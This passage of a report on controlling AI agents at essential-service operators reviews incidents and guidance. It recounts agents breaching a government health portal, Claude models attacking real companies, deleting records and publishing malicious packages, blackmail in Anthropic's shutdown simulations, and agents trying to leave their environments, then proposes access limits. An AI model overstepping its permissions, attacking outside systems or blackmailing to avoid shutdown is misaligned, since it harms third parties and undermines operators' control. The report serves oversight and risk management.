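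Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and objected that OpenAI had not notified the government until 10 September. In September, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of those sites, which belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

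The legal position is also less settled than some reports suggest. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. In the same report, the Australian Federal Police say they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that the access was lawful. The government has since decided to make AI companies report such breaches and to consider changing the criminal law, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

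For an operator of essential services, the Medicare case is in some ways more worrying than the Hugging Face case because the task was ordinary office work, although the damage was far smaller. However, the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so it is not representative of the agents companies can buy.

### The simulated company of 2025

Researchers had seen models overstep in simulations before any of these incidents. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, where each had a harmless business goal and could read and send email without approval. In the best-known scenario, the agent found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario,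 models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Anthropic warned that agents could become insider threats.

Anthropic conceded much of the objection that the scenarios were contrived. The agent had few options besides failure and harm, and the compromising messages appeared close to the news of the shutdown. In a real inbox, those messages would be scattered among thousands of others, and the agent could usually ask someone what to do. A model may treat such a neat setup as a story and supply the expected ending. However, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and only about 7% of those where it stated that it was a test, which counts against this explanation.

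Anthropic found the reverse in simulations in 2026. It asked eight models to complete a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution, and severe harm occurred only in runs where the model described its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but together the two results make it unclear whether a rate measured in a test should be adjusted up or down to account for the test's artificiality.

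The real incidents of 2026 partly answer the objection, because they show that agents also overstep outside invented companies. But in the cases involving its own models, Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. They kept trying to finish an exercise. An operator should probably worry more about an agent that keeps trying to install an update that can't be installed than about one that schemes to avoid replacement.

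### How often it happens

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, which occurred in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. There were fewer incidents than affected runs because four of those runs involved the same model attacking the same organisation.

In all of them, Anthropic had set a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. A configuration error meant that it did. The outcomes differed:

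- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and continued. Anthropic's first report mentions access to several hundred rows of data, and its later assessment adds that the model deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
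- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually kept going, so the stop may have been luck.

Anthropic initially classed these cases as what this report calls misreadings. It described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that judgement. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

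Anthropic missed some transcripts in its first search. When it searched again in August, it found a fourth incident, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. In that incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity.

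Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total is a poor denominator. It covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say in how many it had an open connection and a reason to use it. If the distributor's patching agent performs one run per server per month, or 3,600 a year, a rate of one in 23,500 would mean an incident about every six and a half years. If only 1% of Anthropic's runs offered a real opportunity, the rate among those would be one in 235, or about 15 incidents a year for the distributor. Neither figure is a forecast, and the runs aren't directly comparable, since those that went wrong each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than a routine update.

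Anthropic's later simulations have the opposite problem, because they were designed to provoke bad behaviour. The results below come from two of them. In the hacking exercise, severe harm included planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system. The technical tasks covered software engineering, data engineering and DevOps. DevOps, the work of deploying and running software, is the closest of the three to a patching agent's job.

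| Model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the permitted environment in technical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

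The newest models did best on the technical tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its environment during those tasks, but it caused severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. A good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on the other, and presumably weaker evidence of how it will behave on a company's billing servers.

A deployed agent would probably misbehave less often than these percentages imply. In the hacking exercise, an automated auditor actively tried to draw out harmful behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or ambiguous permissions arise in real work. The models were also right when they called the situation simulated. OpenAI found that the instructions and controlling program it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, but a company that builds its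 own controlling program can't assume it will get the same reduction.

A deployed administrator agent could also be more dangerous because it doesn't have to break out of anything, so a test that counts escape attempts would miss a harmful deletion that its account permits. Safeguards may miss the deletion too. Anthropic checked whether the filter in its Claude Code product would have stopped the three incidents it first reported. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that attack looked so similar to the assigned exercise. A patching agent that wipes the wrong server would also look as if it were doing its assigned work, so a filter might not block it.

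Reports from outside the laboratories add cases but don't show how often incidents happen. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Neither count includes the number of agents in use or the hours they ran. The PocketOS incident is public because the company's founder was angry enough to write about it, and a bank or a water company in the same position would have good reasons to keep quiet. An operator can get a more useful figure by counting how often its own agents attempt something outside their task, including failed attempts.

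## How far the rules for employees and contractors fit

Trusted people sometimes make mistakes, exceed their authority or secretly work for someone else. Security specialists call this problem the insider threat, and many operators of essential services already have a programme to manage it, as well as separate rules for contractors. Some of these rules work just as well for AI agents, which hold the same rights over the same systems, but others rely on things that only people have, such as a past that an employer can check or a job they want to keep.

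### How employers manage insiders

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute publish guides to insider-threat programmes. CISA's definition of the threat covers carelessness and honest mistakes as well as malice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal agencies. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes rules on screening, transfers, departures and outside staff.

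Suppose the distributor hires an administrator to patch its servers by hand. Before she starts, the company confirms her identity, calls her previous employers and, where the law allows, checks for criminal convictions. It then gives her rights to the servers she will maintain but not to payroll, however trustworthy she seems. This is need-to-know access, which applies least privilege to information.

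Once an administrator is at work, software records how she uses her access rights and compares it with her usual pattern. Copying thousands of files at three in the morning would raise an alert. The alert proves little by itself, because she may be repairing an outage, so a small team from security, personnel and legal considers it alongside other information, such as whether she has just resigned. Her colleagues can report concerns to the same team, and they may know about a grievance or a gambling debt that no monitoring software would detect.

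When an employee leaves, the company closes her accounts, collects her laptop, changes any shared passwords she knew and checks what she copied in her last few weeks. If the company dismisses her, it should close her accounts at the moment it tells her, because otherwise she has a reason to do damage and still has access for several hours.

### How contractors get access

Another company chooses and supervises a contractor. If an engineer from the distributor's transformer maker needs to connect through the remote-access gateway, the contract between the two companies sets out which systems the engineer may use, how the maker must vet its staff, how quickly it must report a security breach and who pays for damage.

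An employee of the distributor sponsors the engineer by requesting the account, explaining why the work requires it and answering for its use. The account closes automatically on a set date. The gateway records the session, and for risky work an employee watches live and can cut the connection. The contract gives the distributor the right to audit the maker's records and security practices. NIST's catalogue also calls for outside providers to notify the organisation when staff who hold its credentials leave or transfer.

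### Motive and deterrence

The table compares an agent with the three kinds of account holder that companies already manage. An ordinary service account here means one used by conventional software, such as the distributor's backup script.

| | Employee | Contractor | Ordinary service account | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, grievance, belief, outside pressure | The same, plus loyalty to another employer | None | Pursues an assigned task, sometimes past its limits |
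| Deterrence | Dismissal, prosecution, loss of reputation | Loss of the contract, prosecution | None | None that an operator can rely on |
| Vetting | Background check | Checks by the contractor's employer | Code review and testing | Evaluation of the model with its instructions and tools |
| Speed | Minutes or hours per change | Minutes or hours per change | Seconds, in a fixed sequence | Seconds, in a sequence the model chooses |
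| Number of copies | One | One per named worker | One per running program | As many as the operator starts |
| Susceptibility to hidden instructions | Low, though fraudsters can deceive people | Low, though fraudsters can deceive people | Low, unless the code has a flaw | Varies widely by model and task |
| Legal responsibility | The employee, and often the employer | The contractor, its employer and sometimes the client | The operator or software supplier | The operator, the supplier or both |
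| Removal | Close accounts, collect equipment | End the contract, close the account | Revoke the credential | Stop every copy, revoke every credential |

Insider programmes put a lot of effort into working out who might want to do harm. That effort would be wasted on an agent, which has no debts and doesn't resent a missed promotion. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* argues that the real danger is AI doing exactly what people ask, at scale. That fits a payment agent that clears its overdue invoices by rewriting the payment terms, but not the OpenAI agent that called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

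An outside attacker can also give an employee or an agent a malicious purpose. Recruiting an employee may take months of bribery or flattery, but an instruction hidden in an invoice can redirect the payment agent while it processes the invoice. Checking who can supply text that an agent reads is the equivalent of checking an employee for grievances and debts.

Deterrence is the one measure that fails outright when applied to agents. An administrator who considers deleting the firewall logs knows she could lose her job and perhaps go to prison, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose. A threat in the agent's instructions might change the model's output, as any change to the text can, but there is no penalty behind it, and it could backfire. In the 2025 insider-threat experiment, the blackmail followed messages about shutting the agent down. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law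 firm's summary of that experiment, reports that the models' written reasoning acknowledged ethical violations and then justified them. A code of conduct therefore seems unlikely to achieve much as an agent's main restraint.

The people around the agent can still be deterred. An interviewee in Scientific American argues that humans create agents and assign their tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that". This is an opinion about what the law should do, and courts may divide the blame between operator and supplier unpredictably. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, took a similar position on banks in June. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring. For this accountability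 to affect anyone's behaviour, the accountable manager needs the power to narrow the agent's rights or switch it off.

### Access, vetting and monitoring

The need-to-know rule applies to agents unchanged, and the FSB draft applies least privilege to agents and any sub-agents they start. The case for limiting access is stronger for agents than for employees. Many employees have access they don't need and never misuse it, partly because they expect to be caught. Agents aren't deterred in this way, so the company has less protection against misuse of whatever their accounts permit.

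A background check is useful because the person who behaved well in the last job is the same person who starts the next one. A newly released model has no work history, and its predecessor's record is a poor guide, so the operator needs a substitute. The operator can evaluate the agent by giving it realistic work in a copy of the company's systems and watching what it does when something goes wrong. For the patching agent, the distributor could include an update that can't be installed, a password that gives broad access left in an unrelated file, and a set of update notes with a hidden instruction. The FSB draft also suggests having people try to push an agent outside its limits, and testing how agents interact with one another before and after deployment.

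Unlike a background check, an evaluation lets the company put the same agent through the same difficult workday hundreds of times, which is a big advantage. But an evaluation still can't rule out rare failures. If the patching agent completed 300 test updates without a serious error, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. At the assumed 3,600 runs a year, that could mean about 36 serious errors. The estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work, which experiments have not established.

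The methods used to monitor employees work only in part for agents. An agent works at any hour and faster than any person, so late nights and high volume are no longer useful warning signs. However, its job is much narrower than an administrator's, which makes departures from it easier to define. The FSB draft's examples are an agent that queries databases its task doesn't require and one that opens customer records more broadly than it needs to. The patching agent has no reason to read a personnel file, so a single attempt should trigger an alert. Employers can also monitor an agent more closely than their staff because it has no privacy of its own to protect, although its records may contain other people's personal data.

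Another common technique, comparing an employee with colleagues in the same job, is weaker for agents because copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and then none of them looks unusual.

Companies also need a substitute for reports from colleagues when the worker is an agent. Hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack and only a few tried to hinder it, so a company can't count on one agent to report another. The people who use an agent's work are a better source, provided they have somewhere to report minor oddities. Otherwise, an accounts clerk who notices that a supplier's payment terms have changed for no reason may correct the record and forget about it. The FSB draft also recommends that firms share reports of near-misses and unusual behaviour with one another through secure industry channels.

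### Joining and leaving

In many companies, a change in someone's personnel record causes their account to be opened when they join and closed when they leave. Agents have no personnel record, so an agent's account can outlast its project by years, with nobody responsible for closing it.

The same gap weakens a simple defence against intruders. Security staff can compare the list of accounts with the payroll and investigate any account that doesn't belong to a current employee. The FSB draft describes a scenario from the 2026 edition of a testing library maintained by the UK's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum of financial firms and public authorities. In the scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to get round a financial firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit theft and fraud through them. A payroll comparison could expose the invented staff, but an attacker who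 labelled the accounts as agents would escape it unless the firm also kept a register of its real agents. The firm could base that register on the documented individual identifier that the draft advises giving each agent.

Removing an agent is easier than dismissing a person in some respects, since there is no notice period or employment tribunal, but the departure checklist has to cover more. Switching off the model does not revoke a token that the agent's supplier still holds, as Drift's customers discovered. The distributor would also have to find scheduled jobs, sub-agents, stored memory and any accounts that the agent had created for itself.

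The company also needs someone who can take over the agent's work. The FSB draft describes a kind of "kill switch" that hands operations from an autonomous system back to humans in stages. This handover depends on people who can still do the job. If the distributor laid off its patching staff when it deployed the agent, a manager might hesitate to remove a misbehaving agent because the servers would go unpatched.

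### What transfers from the contractor rules

The contractor rules suit an agent better than the employee rules in one respect, because an outside company usually makes the model and decides how it changes. The rules on sponsors and end dates are easy to apply to an agent. The distributor could name the head of IT operations as the patching agent's sponsor and let the agent's access lapse every six months (an assumed period) unless the sponsor renews it. The FSB draft recommends that staff not monitor an AI system they designed, so the engineer who built the agent would be a poor choice of sponsor.

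AI agents act too fast for live supervision to work. An employee watching the transformer maker's engineer can usually see a mistake coming and cut the connection. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and a person watching the screen would probably have understood it only once it was over. A recording still helps an investigator, but to prevent the damage, the operator needs a control that stops a high-impact action before it runs.

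An operator could in principle use the same contract terms with an AI vendor as with a contractor, but their value depends on its bargaining power. A regional distributor may be an important customer to a local maintenance firm, which will accept strict terms to keep the work. The distributor is unlikely to be as important to a company that sells a language model to millions of users, so it may have to accept that company's standard terms.

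Audit rights are also limited by what an auditor can check. An auditor can check whether a maintenance firm vetted its engineers, because the firm has a file on each of them. At a model supplier, an auditor can examine security, testing records and release procedures, but none of these gives complete assurance about what the model will do on the distributor's servers. The distributor has to run its own evaluation to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

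### Model updates as a change of personnel

An agent's controlling program usually sends each request over the internet to a named model at the supplier. The name may refer to one fixed version or to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. In the second case, the supplier can replace the model between requests. The agent keeps its account, credentials and permissions, and the servers it maintains cannot detect the change. Even a fixed version is temporary, because suppliers eventually retire old models.

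If a maintenance firm sent a different engineer under the same name and badge, the distributor would treat it as a serious breach of contract. A new model version deserves similar treatment because its behaviour can differ considerably. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise but better in the technical tasks. An operator would have been wrong to assume that its approval of the older model covered the newer one, and a single test might have suggested that the newer model was either better or worse.

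Comparing a model update to staff turnover understates the change in one way. When an engineer leaves, the rest of the team stays and can correct the newcomer, but an update can replace every copy of an agent at once, leaving no earlier copy to correct the new ones.

The distributor could handle an update to the patching agent's model as follows, with the figures assumed:

1. The contract requires the supplier to give 30 days' notice of a new version, and the agent stays on the old version in the meantime.
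2. The distributor puts both versions through the same evaluation and compares their tool calls as well as their results.
3. The new version starts with 50 office laptops and no servers, much like a new administrator on probation.
4. After two weeks, the sponsor reviews the records and either extends the new version's access or returns to the old one.

The FSB draft supports part of this. It advises firms to ask, before obtaining a model from outside, how much human oversight the supplier provides when deploying updates and new versions. It also recommends closer monitoring when models change. A supplier's oversight can't replace the operator's, because the supplier doesn't know which of the distributor's 300 servers is the remote-access gateway.

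The best argument against treating every update this way is that delay can leave a company running a less secure model. In Anthropic's coding test, for example, Claude Opus 5 resisted hidden instructions far better than Opus 4.8. A company that spent six weeks vetting the newer model would have been running the more vulnerable one in the meantime. When an update fixes a known weakness, the distributor might do better to run a shorter evaluation first and reduce the agent's rights until the full one is complete.

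The operator can also change the agent without the supplier's help. The FSB warns in its final report that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An employer would review an administrator's access when she moved to a new role. Connecting the payment agent to a second bank, or rewriting its standing instructions, calls for the same kind of review.

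### The "synthetic employees" reversal

During 2026 the FSB changed its position on how far firms should treat AI agents like staff. In its June draft, it suggested that firms adapt their human-resources controls as they use more agents, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". It dropped this suggestion from the final report of 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final report instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB's guidance is not binding and addresses financial firms, but an electricity company also has to decide how far to treat agents like staff.

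The FSB (2026) received comments on the draft from more than 120 organisations and individuals, including banks, insurers, technology companies and public authorities. It said it strengthened its advice on agents because of this feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents pose. CNA gives no specific reason for the removal of "synthetic employees".

One respondent, the industry group Global Financial Markets Association, asked the FSB to keep its approach principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. GFMA (2026) also objected to making the sound practices and case studies prescriptive. Both supporters and opponents of applying personnel rules to AI agents could cite this response. Applying the same controls to whoever does a job, human or not, is arguably technology-neutral, but telling a bank to run its software through personnel procedures could seem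 prescriptive.

The best argument for the draft's wording is that companies already know how to give a new member of staff a unique identity, a manager, a defined role and a leaving date, and their auditors know how to check that they did. Without some such model, companies tend to repeat with agents the mistakes they make with service accounts, such as letting the patching agent share a password with two other programs. The draft also suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls rather than apply them unchanged. The suggestion follows a page of measures that no personnel department would use on a person, such as deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. Elsewhere, the draft recommended access controls designed for agents because those designed for human users have limitations.

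The case against calling agents employees is that the word encourages false assumptions. A manager expects an employee to know that "leave no invoice overdue" doesn't mean "change the payment terms", and so gives shorter instructions and wider access. A manager may also expect an employee who has behaved well for a year to keep doing so, although an agent's model may have changed twice in that time. Calling an agent an employee also suggests that it can take some of the blame. The draft was clear that it can't, but "synthetic employees" is a memorable phrase, and many people will hear it without ever reading the draft.

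The second case is stronger as an argument about language than about controls. An end date for access and a named sponsor both work regardless of how an agent reasons. The FSB's new warning matters most for vetting, supervision and deterrence, which all depend on predicting how someone will behave. But the warning alone gives an operator little to act on. Someone still has to decide who answers for the agent, when its access ends and who tests the next version, and the personnel rules are a sensible place to start.

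## Deciding how much access to grant

Before an operator creates an account for an agent, it has to decide what the account may do. It will usually decide better by considering each action separately than by asking whether to trust the agent with a whole job, such as patching, because most tasks mix harmless actions with dangerous ones. For example, a patching agent needs to read update notes, but that doesn't justify letting it delete log files.

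The operator can make the decision in five steps:

1. List every action the task involves, along with anything else the agent's tools would let it do.
2. Rate each action by its impact, the likelihood of error and how easily someone could reverse the harm.
3. Ask whether a fixed script could perform the action instead.
4. For each remaining action, choose read-only access, propose-only access, limited action or refusal.
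5. Set the conditions for widening or withdrawing the access.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by these three ratings.

### Rating each action

An action's impact depends on what relies on the system it affects. Restarting a billing server overnight causes little disruption, but restarting a hospital server that holds medication records could delay treatment.

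Reversibility is easy to overestimate because harm is often harder to undo than the command that caused it. An administrator can restore a firewall setting in seconds, but that does not remove an intruder who got in while the firewall was off. A bank can recall a payment only if the money is still in the receiving account. The rating should therefore reflect whether someone can undo the harm.

Likelihood is the hardest to rate, and a small chance of error per run can still mean frequent errors when an agent runs often. Suppose the distributor's payment agent handles 500 invoices a day, one per run, and takes one harmful action in every 10,000 runs (both figures assumed). It would then take a harmful action every 20 days on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is about 78%. At the same error rate, the patching agent, with its assumed 3,600 runs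 a year, would take a harmful action only about once every three years, but that action could wipe a server.

It's safer to base access limits on impact and reversibility, and to use a high likelihood only as a reason to tighten them. If the three ratings were averaged, a low likelihood could offset a severe and permanent harm. Likelihood is also the least reliable rating. Anthropic's incident figures, for example, were compatible with rates that differed a hundredfold, depending on which runs counted as real opportunities.

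The operator also has to consider how actions combine. The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major ones. For example, the payment agent is far more dangerous if it can both change bank details and release payments than if it can do only one of these.

### Scripts and levels of access

If a task's steps never vary, a language model adds risk for little benefit. A fixed script performs the same steps every time and does not act on instructions hidden in the material it handles. The agencies advise organisations to consider alternatives to AI agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

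A script with powerful rights can still do serious harm, so it needs limits too. But administrators can often split a task so that the agent does the part that needs judgement and a script makes the change. For example, an agent could read the update notes and work out which servers to restart first, and a script could then install the approved updates.

The four levels of access differ in what the agent can do by itself:

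- With read-only access, the agent can look at information but change nothing. It could still leak what it reads if it can also send messages or open web pages.
- With propose-only access, the agent prepares a change, and a person decides whether it goes ahead.
- With limited action, the agent makes changes without approval, but only within fixed bounds, such as certain machines or a maximum payment.
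- Refusal means that the agent's account has no right to perform the action, whatever its instructions say.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with CISA, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. The agencies, which come from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published it in May 2026. Its recommendations are for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, but they are not binding. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general in nature.

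They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker impersonates it. One example is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
- Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the agent, for instance by checking its permissions only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks include harmful shortcuts. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
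- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. If one agent invents an answer, the next may accept it as fact.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace a decision. If several agents contribute to a wrong payment, an investigator may be unable to tell which one caused the error.

The privilege category is the most relevant to deciding how much access to grant. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

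The agencies advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but at the start of the same document they say that agents already "support mission-critical capabilities". These statements are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, since the opening describes what organisations do and the advice is about what the agencies think they should do. A mission-critical service also includes plenty of minor work, such as sorting maintenance reports.

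But the agencies then recommend safeguards for much riskier work. They want human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and just-in-time credentials for privileged actions. For high-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. Some of these measures could guard against a low-risk agent straying into higher-risk activity, which the agencies also want to prevent. Still, an organisation that strictly followed the low-risk rule would have little reason to give an agent credentials for privileged actions.

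In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more explicit in its July statement on the Hugging Face breach, which told organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". However, the joint guidance still uses the word "only", and the Directorate is just one of the six agencies.

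The low-risk rule works best as a default. An operator that goes beyond it should be able to explain, for each action, why the benefit justifies the risk and what limits the damage. The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk", so the operator has to judge what qualifies either way.

### The OCC's risk tiers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, considers the consequences of failure first and doesn't limit agents to low-risk work. Its 4 November bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. The framework covers activities including payments, credit decisions and fraud detection (OCC, 2026).

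According to *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The table summarises the framework's four illustrative risk tiers as Crowell & Moring describe them.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with partial or full autonomy; high financial or customer impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions |
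| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; a person monitors it and can intervene | AI-assisted underwriting; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions; a person must approve the output; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; people stay in full control | General questions from employees |

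The OCC's central principle is that "control intensity could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC explains that higher-consequence uses may warrant less autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

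Examiners may also consider how sensitive the data is, how broad the agent's permissions are and whether anyone can trace how it reached a result. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Two banks could therefore place the same agent in different tiers.

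The two documents differ on payment agents that act alone. Read literally, the Five Eyes rule means a company shouldn't have one. The OCC puts such agents in the top tier but doesn't tell banks to avoid them, and says it "supports the reasonable adoption" of the technology. The OCC's approach is more useful to an operator that has already decided to use agents for serious work, while the Five Eyes rule requires the operator to justify that decision first.

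An operator can also lower the risk of a use without abandoning it. Code assistance, for example, appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, depending on what it can change. A payment agent that only prepares payments no longer matches the Tier 1 profile, as long as the person who approves them has the time and authority to refuse. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

### The patching agent

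The OCC's examples don't include patching, but the distributor's patching agent acts directly and some of its mistakes would be permanent, so it resembles a Tier 1 use. The table applies the procedure to the agent's main actions. The ratings are assumptions, and another operator might reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
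| Read the inventory, update notes and system logs | Low | Low | Poor if information leaks | Read-only |
| Install updates on laptops | Low | Medium | Good | Limited action |
| Install updates on ordinary servers and restart them | High | Medium | Good if separate backups exist | Propose-only |
| Update or restart the remote-access gateway | Very high | Medium | Poor if engineers need it at the time | Refusal |
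| Change firewall settings | Very high | Low | Poor if an intruder gets in | Refusal |
| Delete log files | High | Low | None without separate copies | Refusal |

The distributor lets the agent update laptops by itself because a bad update to one laptop inconveniences one person. A bad update to all 2,000 would stop office work, so the distributor limits the agent to batches of 50 and makes it stop if more than two laptops in a batch fail. The batch size and failure limit are assumed figures.

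For ordinary servers, the agent reads the notes and proposes a list of updates and an order for the restarts. Once an administrator approves the list, a script installs the updates. An instruction hidden in the notes could still corrupt the list, and the administrator might not notice. But the instruction couldn't make the script change a firewall, because the script has no function for that.

People or scheduled scripts must still do the work that the agent isn't allowed to do. Engineers patch the gateway by hand at a time that suits control room staff, and a scheduled script deletes logs once they reach a set age. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to logs. If the agent needs a firewall change to complete an update, it can report the problem and leave the decision to an administrator.

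### The payment agent

The payment agent fits the OCC's first example of a critical use, because it can release payments of up to £10,000 without approval. With 500 invoices a day, it could in principle pay out £5 million a day without exceeding that limit, so a limit on each payment needs to be combined with a limit on the daily total.

The easiest decision is to deny the agent any right to change suppliers' bank details. These changes are rare compared with invoices, one wrong change diverts every later payment, and the agent reads messages from strangers who want to cause one. A script shouldn't make these changes either, because someone has to check the request with the supplier through a contact the company already trusts. If the agent finds new bank details, it can flag them for a clerk.

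Matching an invoice to an order is safer. A script can compare the amounts when the invoice arrives in a standard format, and the agent can handle irregular ones, such as an invoice that covers parts of three orders. The agent needs to read orders and contracts but does not need to edit them. An error does little harm as long as nobody has released the money.

The remaining permission, releasing payments, should start as propose-only. But reviewing 500 daily proposals for one minute each would take a clerk more than eight hours, and reviewing them for five seconds each would amount to the nominal click that the OCC warns about. That is an argument for later letting the agent release small, routine payments itself, so that clerks have time to examine the large or unusual ones.

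### Widening and withdrawing access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or roll them back. They don't say how much good behaviour is enough, but the rule of three gives a rough idea. An operator needs roughly 30,000 runs without a harmful action to be about 95% confident that an agent takes fewer than one per 10,000 runs.

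At 500 runs a day, the payment agent would reach that number in 60 days. The patching agent, at 3,600 runs a year, would need more than eight years, and its supplier would replace the model several times before then. A good record can therefore justify wider access for an agent that does many small tasks, but not for one that does fewer, more consequential ones. For the patching agent, the distributor would do better to limit the damage an error can cause, for example by keeping backups where the agent can't reach them, and then widen access one group of servers at a time.

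The distributor might set these stages for the payment agent, with all figures assumed:

1. For 60 days, the agent only proposes payments. Clerks record every proposal they correct or reject.
2. If no harmful proposal appears in 30,000 checked invoices, the agent may release payments of up to £500, to a total of £5,000 a day. The supplier's bank details must have been the same for at least 90 days.
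3. After another 60 days, the head of finance may raise the limits to £2,000 and £20,000, or leave them alone.

The first stage carries little risk because a clerk must approve the agent's work before any money moves. But its results are only as reliable as the clerks' checks, since a poor agent will have a perfect record if the clerk approves everything.

Operators should withdraw access more quickly than they widen it, and on less evidence. If the agent tries to edit a contract, the distributor can return it to propose-only access the same day, even if the contract system refused the request and nobody lost money. Similarly, according to Mayer Brown, OCC examiners may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. To apply that standard, the operator needs a written purpose specific enough to test, such as "may read contracts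 but not edit them" rather than "helps with accounts payable," which would permit almost anything.

A change of model, tools or instructions should also return the agent to an earlier stage, since the 30,000 invoices tested a different agent.

### The cost of refusing

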